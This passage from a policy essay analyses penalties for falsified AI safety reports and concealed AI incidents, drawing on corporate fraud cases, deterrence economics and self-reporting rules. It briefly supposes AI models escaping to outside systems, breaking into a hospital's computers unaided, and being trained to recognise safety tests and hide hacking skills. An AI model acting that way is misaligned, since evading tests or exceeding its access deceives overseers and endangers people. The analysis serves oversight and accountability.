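Anthropic's July 30 report described three incidents in which Claude models had reached real systems, but a later review found a fourth that the first scan had missed. If the scan was the only reason for the omission, the report was incomplete but honest. If messages showed that an employee had found the fourth incident before July 30 and that a manager had cut it from the report, they would be evidence of falsification. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe no such evidence. Anthropic's later disclosure of the missing incident also suggests good faith, though a company might also disclose an incident because it expected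 outsiders to find it.

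## Who is punished, and by what means besides fines

A falsified record usually involves several people. In the hacking example, an engineer changes 57 to 47 in the log, an executive approves the model report, and an outside auditor signs off on it. California, New York and Illinois would collect a penalty only from the company. The engineer, executive and auditor could go to prison under older criminal laws, but only if prosecutors proved what each of them knew.

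### Four possible defendants

The company is usually the easiest party to hold liable, since it is generally responsible for what employees do on its behalf, even if company policy forbade it. But shareholders bear much of the cost of a fine, and most of them had no part in the falsification.

The engineer is often the easiest person to convict, because the edit came from their account. A manager's order is no defence, although prosecutors may offer leniency if the engineer testifies about who gave the order.

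Executives are harder to convict because prosecutors generally have to show that they ordered the falsification, joined in it or deliberately avoided learning about it. Food and drug law is an exception. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse. He had delegated the cleaning, but he had the authority to make sure it was done. No frontier AI law contains a rule like this. Applying one to falsification would be harsh, since an altered score is much easier to hide from an executive than an infestation is.

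An auditor who knowingly vouches for a false score can also be prosecuted. One who was fooled by an edited log has committed no crime, though a client or investor might sue over careless work.

### What an officer swears to under Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies whose executives claimed not to have known about them. The act requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify its financial reports.

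Section 302 covers companies that file periodic reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The two officers certify that they have read the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission. They also accept responsibility for internal controls, the procedures meant to bring problems to their attention. They certify that they have told the auditors about significant weaknesses in those controls and any fraud by managers.

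Section 906 requires a second certificate, backed by criminal penalties. According to the Federalist Society's *Memorandum Concerning Criminal Penalties of Section 906 of the Sarbanes Oxley Statute*, the officers certify, among other things, that the report fairly presents the company's finances "in all material respects". An officer who signs knowing that the report does not meet the certified requirements can receive up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the officer signs "willfully", the maximums under the U.S. Code are 20 years and $5 million. The higher penalties also require knowledge, so it is unclear what "willfully" adds. It may mean that the officer must also know that signing is unlawful.

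Refusing to sign does not necessarily protect an executive from prosecution. *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, H.R. 3763* (Biden, 2003) describes a Justice Department letter confirming that prosecutors could use existing criminal law against executives who failed to certify.

Prosecutors must prove that an executive who signed a false certification knew it was false. Richard Scrushy, the head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. All five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in its accounting fraud, but Scrushy said they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

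### Extending certification to safety reports

No American frontier AI law requires executives to certify safety reports the way Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires them to certify a public company's annual report. Section 302 would cover a safety claim in an annual report if the claim mattered to investors, but it doesn't cover system cards or incident reports.

The FRONTIER Act bill, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would require an outside assessor's lead partner to certify that the assessment "is accurate and does not omit any material information". Nobody at the developer would have to certify the transparency report, even though the developer's staff ran the tests and know much more about them.

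A safety certificate could require the chief executive and the head of safety to swear that:

- they have read the report and the safety team's conclusions;
- to their knowledge, the results are true and the report leaves out no run that would change its conclusion;
- the company has a working procedure for telling them about altered scores and staff objections;
- they have told the auditor about every problem they know of with the tests.

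The third statement is the most useful. In the earlier example, an engineer knew the final run had scored 57, while whoever wrote the model report innocently used 47. A chief executive who had sworn that the company compared its reports with its logs, knowing it did not, would have lied about the procedure even without knowing the score. Signing would also give executives a selfish reason to ask for the log and make it easier for safety staff to get their attention.

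The most common objection is that certificates produce defensive paperwork. An executive who has to sign will ask managers to sign first, and the managers will ask the engineers. The result may be 40 signatures from people who each checked very little. The engineer at the bottom has the least power to delay a release and may take the blame. The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports can become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises developers to review the role of legal privilege in their audits. Executives facing prison would have an even stronger reason to have lawyers handle the evidence.

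If the law let the company choose who signs a certificate, the company could make a scapegoat of a safety manager who cannot stop a release. Sarbanes-Oxley avoids this by requiring the chief executive to sign. A safety law should do the same, and should state that collecting signatures from subordinates is not a defence for an executive who knew the certificate was false.

### Volkswagen, Takata, Boeing and Uber

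| Company | False or hidden record | Charges | Company's penalty | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Diesel cars cut their emissions when software detected an official test | Conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by false statements | $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties | US courts imprisoned two employees, for 40 months and seven years |
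| Takata | Altered test data on airbag inflators | Wire fraud | $1 billion, mostly compensation | Prosecutors indicted three executives, but no US court appears to have tried them |
| Boeing | Incomplete account of 737 MAX flight-control software | Conspiracy to defraud the United States | Agreements worth $2.5 billion in 2021 and about $1.1 billion in 2025, including compensation | A jury acquitted Mark Forkner |
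| Uber | 2016 data breach hidden from a federal regulator | For security chief Joe Sullivan, obstruction and concealing a felony; none for Uber | $148 million settlement with the states | Sullivan received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine |

Volkswagen programmed its cars to meet emissions limits only during regulators' tests, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. A frontier developer would do much the same if it trained a model to recognise safety tests and hide its hacking skills. James Liang, an engineer who helped design Volkswagen's software, and Oliver Schmidt, a manager who misled regulators about it, went to prison in the United States. Prosecutors there also charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, who denies wrongdoing, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States. In 2025, a German court convicted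 four other former managers and engineers and sentenced two of them to prison.

The Volkswagen case is discouraging for supporters of certification. For years, the company falsely certified to American regulators that its diesel cars met emissions standards. The certificates made the lie easier to prosecute but did not prevent it. Requiring the chief executive to certify in his own name might have worked better, since the routine filings put no top executive at personal legal risk.

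Takata's airbag inflators could explode and spray metal into the car, and they have killed more than 30 people worldwide. Only $25 million of the company's $1 billion penalty was a criminal fine. Most of the rest was compensation for carmakers, which had bought the inflators relying on false data. Takata filed for bankruptcy four months after pleading guilty in 2017, and the indicted executives stayed in Japan. A larger fine would have done little to deter a company that was already failing. The main deterrent therefore had to be the threat of prison, which was weak because the executives were out of prosecutors' reach. Most of the largest frontier AI developers are American, so their executives would be easier to prosecute in the United States.

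The Boeing case shows that the search for one guilty person can fail. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about MCAS, software that could push a plane's nose down. Because the agency did not know that MCAS could operate at low speeds, pilots' manuals and training left the system out. Two crashes in which MCAS played a part killed 346 people.

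Prosecutors charged one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, with defrauding Boeing's airline customers. In an internal message, he had written that he "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", and the last word helped his defence. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours. The acquittal shows how easily a case against a junior employee can fail when other people in the company had the important knowledge. Boeing's own admission was never tested at trial, so the acquittal does not show that it was untrue.

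In 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had breached its deferred prosecution agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal, partly because of how it would have chosen an independent monitor. Under a new agreement in 2025, prosecutors agreed to drop the charge without a guilty plea. The judge criticised that deal too, but he approved the dismissal in November 2025 because he thought he had little power to refuse it. Dennis Muilenburg, the former chief executive, paid $1 million in 2022 to settle SEC claims that he misled investors about the plane's safety, without admitting or denying them.

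The conviction of Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, is the closest precedent for punishing an executive who hides an AI incident. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber when hackers stole data on 57 million people in 2016. Ten days before he learned of the theft, Sullivan testified to the commission about the company's security. He arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward honest researchers, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. A jury convicted him in 2022, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025. Uber avoided charges after its new management disclosed the breach and cooperated.

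When Uber's new chief executive asked about the incident in 2017, Sullivan's staff drafted a summary, and prosecutors said Sullivan removed details about the stolen data before passing it on. A chief executive who had signed a safety certificate based on that summary would have sworn to something false without knowing it. A certificate therefore works best if the signer has to see the original records.

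One of Sullivan's two crimes, concealing a felony, would often not apply to AI incidents. It requires that someone committed a felony and that the defendant took active steps to hide it. If spies stole a model's weights, an executive who paid them to keep quiet could be guilty. If a model broke into a hospital's computers on its own, there might be no felony. Sullivan's other crime, obstruction, would still apply if an agency had already opened a proceeding.

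### Outside auditors and their immunity

The FRONTIER Act bill forbids a licensed outside assessor to "knowingly make a material misrepresentation or omission" in a report. But the civil penalties in that part of the bill apply only to developers, so the main punishment for an assessor is losing its licence. Prosecutors could also use the federal false-statements law, because assessors must send their reports to the Commerce Department.

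The bill would also make assessors immune from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophic risk that materialises. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects makers of emergency medical products such as vaccines. Under that definition, the wrongdoer must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose and ignored an obvious and very serious risk. Plaintiffs could not demand the assessor's documents until a judge had dealt with any early motion to dismiss the case.

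An assessor might discover the altered hacking score and certify 47 anyway to keep the client. If the model then carried out a cyberattack that cost banks $2 billion but injured nobody, the banks could not sue the assessor under the bill, even with a signed confession.

There is a decent argument for giving assessors some immunity. Few insurers would cover a small testing organisation against a catastrophe costing billions of dollars, so without protection there might be no assessors to hire. This justifies protecting honest mistakes, and perhaps careless ones, but not deliberate lies. A simple amendment could remove the immunity from any assessor that knowingly misrepresented its findings.

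Under the licensing rules, the government must revoke an assessor's licence if a model the assessor verified turns out to be inadequately safe, unless the assessor had reported the weakness and the developer failed to fix it. This exception rewards assessors for reporting developers' failures, but it doesn't protect an assessor that finds a flaw in its own work, so that assessor has a reason to keep quiet. Giving assessors credit for promptly correcting their own mistakes would help.

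Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the lead auditor to sign the annual audit report, certifying its results. The act's penalties don't apply to auditors, but it doesn't give them immunity either, so a victim or prosecutor would have to rely on ordinary fraud or negligence law.

The act requires an audit only of "this Section", which contains the rules on safety frameworks, model reports and false statements. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so an auditor would have to consider whether a model report was misleading, but would not clearly have to check whether the developer had reported every critical safety incident. Skadden describes the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the act.

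California passed two laws about auditors in 2026. One of them, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), will require AI auditors who check compliance with state law to register with the state from 2029. They must keep the evidence for their findings for 10 years and sign a statement that they followed the law's requirements. The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. A deliberate lie in an audit report would surely violate the law's requirement that auditors use objective and impartial judgment, although the law does not expressly ban knowing misrepresentations.

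The second law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires the state to start designating expert verification organisations by January 2028. An early version would have helped certified developers defend themselves in injury lawsuits, but lawmakers dropped that provision. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the scheme voluntary, so a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny can stay out.

None of these laws fully solves the problem of who pays for assessments. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided free. That does not suggest METR softened its findings. But an assessor that depends on the developer it assesses for access and computing power can lose both if it is too critical, and a rule against paying for favourable results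 doesn't remove that pressure.

### Punishments other than fines

The most severe sanction would be to stop a developer from selling or using a model. The FRONTIER Act bill reserves suspension for imminent catastrophic risks, so a proven lie about a less dangerous model would not be enough. An emergency order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, with renewals. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer if it refuses.

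Suspension makes the most sense when the false record was the reason for releasing the model. If a developer's framework barred release above a score of 50 and the model really scored 57, suspending sales until the safeguards are ready puts the company where it would have been if it had reported the true score. California did something similar when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits. But hospitals and other customers may depend on the model. A regulator could reduce the damage by stopping new sales while letting existing customers keep a restricted version, and the federal bill allows partial suspensions of this kind.

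Federal agencies can also bar a company from new contracts, normally for up to three years, if it has falsified records or made false statements. They can do this without a criminal conviction if other evidence is strong enough. In 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP from new federal contracts after the company agreed to plead guilty over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and it lifted the suspension in 2014. The threat would be weaker against a frontier developer whose models the military considers essential, since agencies can make exceptions. It would also have little effect on a company with no government business.

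An independent monitor checks whether a company has changed its behaviour. A judge can require one as a condition of probation, but prosecutors more often include one in a settlement. Volkswagen and Takata had monitors. Boeing's 2021 agreement did not include one, and the company later breached the agreement. A monitor might have prevented the breach, but this comparison cannot prove it. Boeing's 2025 agreement used a compliance consultant instead of a monitor. A monitor at a frontier developer would be useful if they could read test logs without notice, but reviewing only policies would mostly produce more paperwork.

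Compulsory retesting suits falsified evaluations particularly well. A sensible order would cover every important test in the report, because a company that falsified its hacking results may also have falsified its results on biological weapons. The federal bill would allow such an order only for very large developers. The new tests should also be unpredictable. After the Volkswagen scandal, the Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it might test cars under additional driving conditions, which made it harder to program a car to recognise the test.

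Retesting does not help customers who have already relied on the old score, so a developer should also have to publish a correction. In *Warner-Lambert v. FTC* (1977), an American appeals court upheld a similar order, which required the manufacturer of Listerine to state in its advertising that the mouthwash did not prevent colds or sore throats. A frontier developer could be required to put the true score at the top of the original model report and email it to every business customer.

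When a court orders an AI developer to publish a correction, speed matters more than wording, because a frontier model may be obsolete within a year. In 2006 a federal judge ordered tobacco companies to publish corrections about the dangers of smoking, but appeals over the text delayed the first newspaper and television statements until 2017. An AI law could avoid much of that delay by setting the form of the correction in advance, leaving only the true result and the date of the false report to fill in.

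## How large a penalty deters concealment, and what credit self-reporting should earn

Suspensions, retests and corrections come after a lie. A developer deciding whether to lie will compare what it could gain with what it might lose, and economists have a simple way to calculate how large the possible loss must be to deter lying.

### The smallest penalty that deters

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to do better from it than from other uses of their time and money. Suppose a developer gains *G* by hiding a bad test result, and there is a chance *p* that it will have to pay a penalty *F*. On average the penalty costs it *p* times *F*, so hiding the result stops being profitable when

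*pF* ≥ *G*, or equivalently *F* ≥ *G*/*p*.

To deter falsified safety reports, the penalty has to be twice what the developer gains by lying if the government catches half of all lies, and ten times the gain if it catches one in ten. A lie counts as caught only if the regulator can prove it. If regulators would discover 60% of lies but could prove only half of those, the catch rate is 30%.

In the hacking example, the developer can report the true score of 57 and delay the release until it adds safeguards, or report 47 and release on time. The calculation below uses invented figures and makes these assumptions:

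- the delay would cost $1 billion in profit, and lying avoids all of it;
- there is a 30% chance that the government discovers the lie, proves it and collects the penalty;
- the company keeps the $1 billion even if it has to pay the penalty;
- the company cares only about its average profit, and the lie has no other cost;
- the court imposes the maximum penalty;
- the false report stays online for 90 days, and the company's turnover is $20 billion a year.

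The penalty then has to be at least $1 billion divided by 0.3, or about $3.33 billion. The table compares that figure with three kinds of penalty from existing or proposed laws.

| Penalty | Maximum in this example | Average cost at a 30% chance | Share of the $3.33 billion needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of $1 million per violation | $1 million | $300,000 | 0.03% |
| $1 million a day for 90 days | $90 million | $27 million | 2.7% |
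| 3% of annual turnover | $600 million | $180 million | 18% |

All three maximums are smaller than the gain, so lying would be profitable even if the company were certain to be caught. The daily penalty would take more than nine years to reach $3.33 billion, but the federal government generally has only five years to sue for a civil penalty. A fine of 3% of turnover would be large enough only if the company's turnover were at least $111 billion.

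The result depends heavily on the cost of the delay. If the delay cost $100 million instead of $1 billion, the necessary penalty would be $333 million. The 3% fine would comfortably exceed that, but the $1 million cap would still be far too small.

Taking back the gain helps but isn't enough. Even if the government could recover the $1 billion whenever it proved the lie, it would also have to impose a penalty of about $2.33 billion. Otherwise, a company that lied would lose nothing if caught and keep $1 billion if not.

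A higher chance of detection reduces the penalty needed. If the chance is 60%, $1.67 billion would be enough. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to a change in the chance of conviction than in the punishment. If that is true of AI developers, the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose could deter more lies than a larger fine would.

Economists often base the penalty on harm instead of gain. In *Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) set the best fine at the harm divided by the chance of detection. This lets people act when they would gain more than others would lose, which makes sense for a factory that cannot cheaply avoid some pollution. It makes less sense for a false safety score, because the developer could add the safeguards and sell the same model honestly. *G*/*p* is therefore a reasonable minimum, even if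 a law also raises the penalty when the concealed harm is greater.

Turnover is only a rough substitute for gain, because a huge company may hide a flaw in a minor product, while a small one may depend on a single release to survive. Friedman (1981) concluded that for many crimes an efficient fine should vary with the offender's income, but found it surprisingly complicated to say whether the rich should pay more or less.

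### What the formula leaves out

A developer caught lying can lose customers as well as pay a fine. If it would lose $2 billion in business once people learned of the lie, the fine needed to deter the lie would be only $1.33 billion. Cruise's losses of this kind far exceeded its government penalties. But companies also have a reason to lie about a dangerous score, because reporting it honestly may drive customers away. A developer whose customers have no good alternative may lose little business whether it reports the score honestly or is caught lying.

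A fine deters less when it is paid later. If the company would pay four years after the lie and could earn 10% a year on its money, the fine would have to rise from $3.33 billion to about $4.9 billion to have the same effect.

A company also cannot pay more than it has. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) shows that a fine deters too little when the harm exceeds the offender's wealth. A start-up with $500 million in assets can lose at most $500 million, whatever the statute says, so a 30% chance of paying that amount deters concealment only if the company expects to gain less than $150 million from it. Start-ups often have the most to lose from a delay, since they may run out of money before the release. A law could require them to carry insurance for penalties, but an insured company would have less to fear from a fine unless the insurer inspected its records.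 Prison sentences and better detection are more promising for these companies.

The person who decides to lie may not share the company's interests. Suppose an executive will receive a $20 million bonus if the model ships on time and expects to leave within two years. Shareholders would pay most of a fine on the company. If the chance of being caught is 30%, taking back the bonus would not deter the executive, who would still keep it 70% of the time. An executive who is caught would have to lose at least $67 million, including the bonus.

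The chance of convicting an individual is probably lower than the chance of penalising the company, because prosecutors must prove what that person knew. At a 5% chance of conviction, the punishment would have to feel as bad as losing $400 million to deter an executive. Few executives could pay such a fine, but some might think several years in prison was at least that bad. A company may also reimburse some of an executive's legal costs, but prison is harder to shift onto shareholders. A much milder penalty would deter an engineer with no bonus at stake.

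### How a larger penalty encourages a better cover-up

So far the calculation has treated the 30% chance of getting caught as fixed, but a company can lower it by hiding evidence. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, argues that enforcement theory has largely ignored this. A penalty discourages the offence, but it also gives anyone who still commits it more reason to avoid detection.

Under a $1 million cap, cutting the chance of detection from 30% to 20% is worth only $100,000 to the developer. With a penalty of $3.33 billion, the same cut is worth $333 million, which gives the developer reason to spend heavily on lawyers and on deleting records. If that spending achieved the cut, the penalty needed to deter the lie would rise to $5 billion, which would make the cover-up even more valuable.

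Punishing tampering separately can deter it, but the penalty may have to be larger than the one for the false score. Suppose that deleting the test transcripts would lower the chance of proving the false score from 30% to 10%, which would reduce the company's expected penalty by $667 million. If the deletion had a 15% chance of being proved, the penalty for it would have to be at least $4.4 billion, more than the penalty for the false score. A fixed $1 million penalty for tampering would make almost no difference.

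Punishing the deletion of a record creates the same problem again, because an executive who fears that punishment has a reason to delete the record of the deletion. Equal penalties for both cover-ups don't solve this. An executive spends money on hiding the deletion only if doing so lowers the overall chance of punishment, and raising both penalties equally makes that reduction more valuable. In theory, each layer of cover-up needs a higher penalty than the one before, but Sanchirico doubts that courts could reliably tell the layers apart.

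Tampering penalties are still worth having. He wants the law to rely on them less, not abolish them. They should be added to the penalty for the original lie and be larger than it. Federal criminal law already does something like this for individuals by setting longer maximum sentences for tampering with records than for false statements. Stanley (1995) argues that penalties should depend partly on the amount of concealment, if courts can measure it cheaply. A developer that altered its score and then wiped the transcripts would then face a larger penalty than one that only altered the score.

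A weaker option is to let a court assume that a missing log contained a failing score. This is sensible and easy to apply, but the worst a company faces under this rule is the penalty it was trying to avoid. A company with a failing score may therefore still prefer to delete the log.

Sanchirico prefers to make hiding evidence less effective. A developer that has sent a digital fingerprint of its log to a regulator gains less from editing the log later. Investigators can also question witnesses without letting them consult prepared notes, which makes a detailed false story harder to keep straight. Prosecutors can offer leniency to employees who secretly kept copies of documents their managers told them to destroy.

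Companies can be penalised heavily for hiding evidence even when they destroy documents routinely. The chip manufacturer Rambus allegedly held an annual "shred day". Companies often defend such programmes as ordinary housekeeping, but they could not use that excuse for test logs they had a duty to keep.

Tabbach, in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, disputes part of this argument. Tabbach argues that hiding evidence costs offenders money, so it can itself act as a punishment and may be cheaper for society than prison. Tabbach also questions whether the possibility of cover-ups is generally a reason to keep penalties below the maximum. The argument about costs seems weak for safety records, because a developer that hides a dangerous score leaves its customers exposed, whereas a thief who hides evidence has already done the damage.

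### How large the discount for self-reporting must be

A developer that has already published a false score might still admit it if the penalty for doing so were low enough. According to *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994), someone who stays silent expects to pay *pF*, the full penalty *F* multiplied by the probability *p* of being caught, so they will report themselves if the reduced penalty is no more than *pF*. The discount therefore has to be at least *F*(1 − *p*).

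With a full penalty of $3.33 billion and a 30% chance of detection, the reduced penalty for self-reporting can be at most $1 billion, a discount of 70%. Lying is still not profitable with this discount, because $1 billion is what the company gained. The government saves the cost of an investigation, and customers learn about the danger sooner.

The discount should shrink as the evidence accumulates. The later percentages in the table are invented too.

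| Stage | Chance of paying the full penalty without reporting | Highest reduced penalty the company would accept | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any inquiry | 30% | $1 billion | 70% |
| After an inquiry opens | 60% | $2 billion | 40% |
| After investigators obtain the original log | 90% | $3 billion | 10% |

If the 70% discount were still available late in an inquiry, a developer could lie, wait to see whether anyone noticed, and confess only when investigators were about to prove the case. It would then gain $1 billion from the lie and face a 30% chance of paying $1 billion, or $300 million on average. The 70% discount should therefore end before the company learns of an inquiry. A smaller discount can still reward later confessions that save investigators time.

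Kaplow and Shavell's model leaves out a cost that matters a great deal to AI developers. A company that confesses may also face lawsuits, lose customers and have to suspend sales. Suppose these losses come to $1 billion whether the company confesses or someone else exposes it. A company that stays silent then has a 30% chance of losing $4.33 billion (the full $3.33 billion penalty plus the $1 billion), for an average cost of $1.3 billion. Confessing costs $1 billion plus the reduced penalty, so the reduced penalty can be no more than $300 million, a discount of at least 91%.

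Waiving a small penalty gives a company little reason to confess. Under a $1 million cap, even a complete waiver would persuade a rational company to confess only if its other losses were below about $429,000, which would rarely be the case.

The Justice Department's Criminal Division adopted a policy in May 2025 that promised not to prosecute companies that reported themselves, cooperated fully and fixed the problem, unless there were aggravating circumstances. A company had to come forward before disclosure or a government investigation was imminent, and it still had to give up its profits from the crime. In the AI example, those profits would be about $1 billion, the same amount the formula requires. But prosecutors might struggle to calculate what a company had gained by avoiding a delay.

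The Environmental Protection Agency has a similar policy for pollution violations. A company that finds a violation through systematic checks and reports it within 21 days can avoid the part of the penalty based on the violation's seriousness, although the agency may still recover what the company saved by breaking the rules. Sanchirico reports that the violations companies disclosed under this policy were disproportionately minor. This may be because companies confess to small violations to keep investigators away from large ones. A developer might likewise admit to mislabelling a chart in the hope that nobody asks for transcripts that would reveal something worse. A company should therefore get credit only for what it discloses, and should lose that credit if it knowingly left out a more serious violation.

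Some developers will stay silent even with a well-designed discount. Kaplow and Shavell point out that offenders may underestimate the penalty or the chance of detection, may not realise they broke the law, or may know that detection is especially unlikely in their case.

Giving the company credit for self-reporting is also not enough to make employees talk. According to Angelucci and Han, company reporting schemes often protect the employees involved too, but schemes that let employees report on their own are rare. An engineer who changed the score on a manager's orders has good reason to stay silent if only the company can earn leniency. If the law offered separate credit to the first employee who reported, and the company then lost its largest discount, the company and its employees would each have a reason to report quickly.

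### The risk that developers test less

The strongest objection to heavy penalties is that they may leave the public with less information. Developers may run fewer tests, so that they have fewer results they could be punished for falsifying, and write fewer memos that investigators could find.

Suppose a hacking test has a 20% chance of producing a score above the limit, which would delay the release at a cost of $1 billion. Running the test then has an expected cost of $200 million, plus the cost of computing. If the law prohibits only lying, the developer can avoid these costs by not testing. A heavy penalty for lying makes skipping the test more tempting because it removes the option of running the test and lying about the result.

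Heavy penalties also give honest companies a reason to publish fewer safety reports. Suppose a careful developer publishes ten a year, and each has a 1% chance of containing an honest mistake that a court wrongly treats as a lie. With a penalty of $3.33 billion for each such mistake, the developer would pay an average of $333 million a year, and it could reduce that amount by publishing less.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that Japan's nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so that critical safety problems persisted despite formal compliance. The example shows that an industry can follow its procedures and still avoid learning about a danger, though it does not establish that heavy penalties were the cause.

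The best way to deal with missing tests is to make important tests mandatory. A regulator can easily notice that a required result is missing, so the chance of detection is close to 100% and a penalty of about $200 million would be enough in this example. Negligence law also gives developers a reason to test. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 ruling against the owner of a tugboat that had no working radio receiver, even though tugboats commonly went without one. A developer that skipped an affordable test could likewise be negligent even if its competitors skipped it too, but it would be held liable only if someone was harmed and sued.

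Requiring tests does less to prevent half-hearted testing. A regulator can require 100 hacking tasks, but it is much harder to require engineers to try their best to make the model succeed. A rule also cannot require a test for a danger that nobody has thought of yet. The developer that looks hardest is the most likely to discover a new danger, and it may be the first to bear the consequences of finding one.

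The good-faith exception protects honest developers, and it matters more as penalties grow. If it cut the chance of a wrongful penalty from 1% per report to 0.1%, a careful developer's average cost would fall from $333 million a year to $33 million. A law with penalties in the billions should probably reserve them for people who knew the statement was false and impose much smaller ones for carelessness. The exception is hard to apply, because nobody can say with confidence what counts as a reasonable test in such a young field. It also lets a dishonest company claim that it acted in good faith.

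It is much harder to stop people from writing less down than to stop them from deleting what they wrote. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* argues that the law cannot practically punish every way of avoiding detection, and gives the failure to create incriminating evidence as an example. If the law punishes only the deletion of memos, executives may discuss bad results by telephone instead, and the penalty may deter nothing. A duty to record every test run automatically would preserve the scores but not what the executives said about them.

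Developers may also report too much. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year, partly because a bank can be penalized for failing to report a suspicious payment but rarely for reporting an innocent one. An AI developer could bury a serious escape among thousands of trivial alerts. Regulators could require immediate notice only for serious incidents and a monthly summary of the rest. Because the developer would then decide which incidents were serious, regulators would have to check a sample of those it classed as minor.

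Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which are limited protections from liability, for good-faith safety research and auditing. Auditors would have to follow established best practices to qualify, and the protection should not leave victims with nobody to sue. Safe harbours could encourage outside testers to look for dangers that developers would prefer not to find.

### What aviation does with near misses

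Aviation has reduced the fear of reporting without giving up penalties. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration began collecting confidential reports of safety problems, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received about two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others.

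NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. If the FAA independently discovers a violation, it can still record a finding against the pilot, but it will waive the fine or suspension if the pilot reported to NASA within 10 days. The waiver covers only inadvertent violations. It doesn't apply to crimes or accidents, or to a pilot who has committed another violation in the past five years.

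A similar system could help with AI incidents that fall outside the reporting laws. Suppose an engineer gives a model the wrong network permissions, and the model briefly reaches an outside computer without harming anyone. The engineer could report the mistake to an independent body, which would warn other developers. An engineer who changed the log to hide the escape would get no protection, because the change was deliberate.

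Anonymity would be much harder to preserve in AI than in aviation. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, and a description of an unusual escape could reveal which model was involved. The independent body might have to combine several incidents before publishing, which would delay the warning. Aviation's system also mainly protects individuals, whereas an AI company would worry about lawsuits and competitors. Lawmakers could bar plaintiffs from using the near-miss report in court but still let them obtain the original logs. If the logs were protected too, a company could shield any embarrassing record by attaching it to a report.

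### Who can refuse to answer

A duty to report one's own violations can conflict with the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from forcing people to incriminate themselves. Companies don't have this privilege. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an employee who keeps a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate the employee. Prosecutors may use the records against the employee but may not tell the jury that the employee produced them. So neither a developer nor the engineer who keeps its test logs can use the privilege to withhold them.

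The engineer can still refuse to explain the logs if the answers might be incriminating, but the privilege against self-incrimination does not protect false answers. In *Brogan v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a union official who had falsely answered "no" when federal investigators asked whether he had taken money from an employer. An engineer who falsely tells the FBI "I never touched the score" can likewise be guilty of a crime they would have avoided by declining to answer.

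The law is less settled on whether individuals can be required to report themselves. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government could not punish a gambler who invoked the privilege after failing to register for a gambling tax, because registering would have helped prosecutors convict him of illegal gambling. Three years later, in *California v. Byers*, it upheld a law that requires drivers involved in accidents to stop and give their names. The main opinion stressed that the law applied to all drivers and that most accidents involve no crime. A duty to report AI incidents looks more like the drivers' duty, since most incidents are not crimes either, but a rule requiring engineers to report any score they had falsified would look more like the gambling registration.

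European law gives companies slightly more protection. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the European Commission can demand documents and factual answers from a company but cannot force it to admit that it broke the law. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, the Commission could ask a developer what its model scored and who approved the report, but could not make it say whether it had misled the Commission.

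Lawmakers who want reliable self-reporting should therefore place the duty on the company and give individuals a reason to speak voluntarily. If an American engineer still refuses, prosecutors can obtain an order compelling the engineer to testify by guaranteeing that they will not use the testimony, or any evidence derived from it, against the engineer. They may consider this worthwhile if the engineer can say which executive ordered the change from 57 to 47.

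## Grading the penalty by the harm concealed

The formula for the smallest deterrent penalty includes what a developer gains by lying but not how dangerous the concealed information is. A law could also make the penalty rise with the danger, so that hiding a model's ability to help build a biological weapon would be punished more severely than hiding its ability to guess passwords. Several existing laws on false records do something like this, but they measure the danger in different ways, and the choice of measure can determine which of two lies looks worse.

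### Five dollars or five thousand

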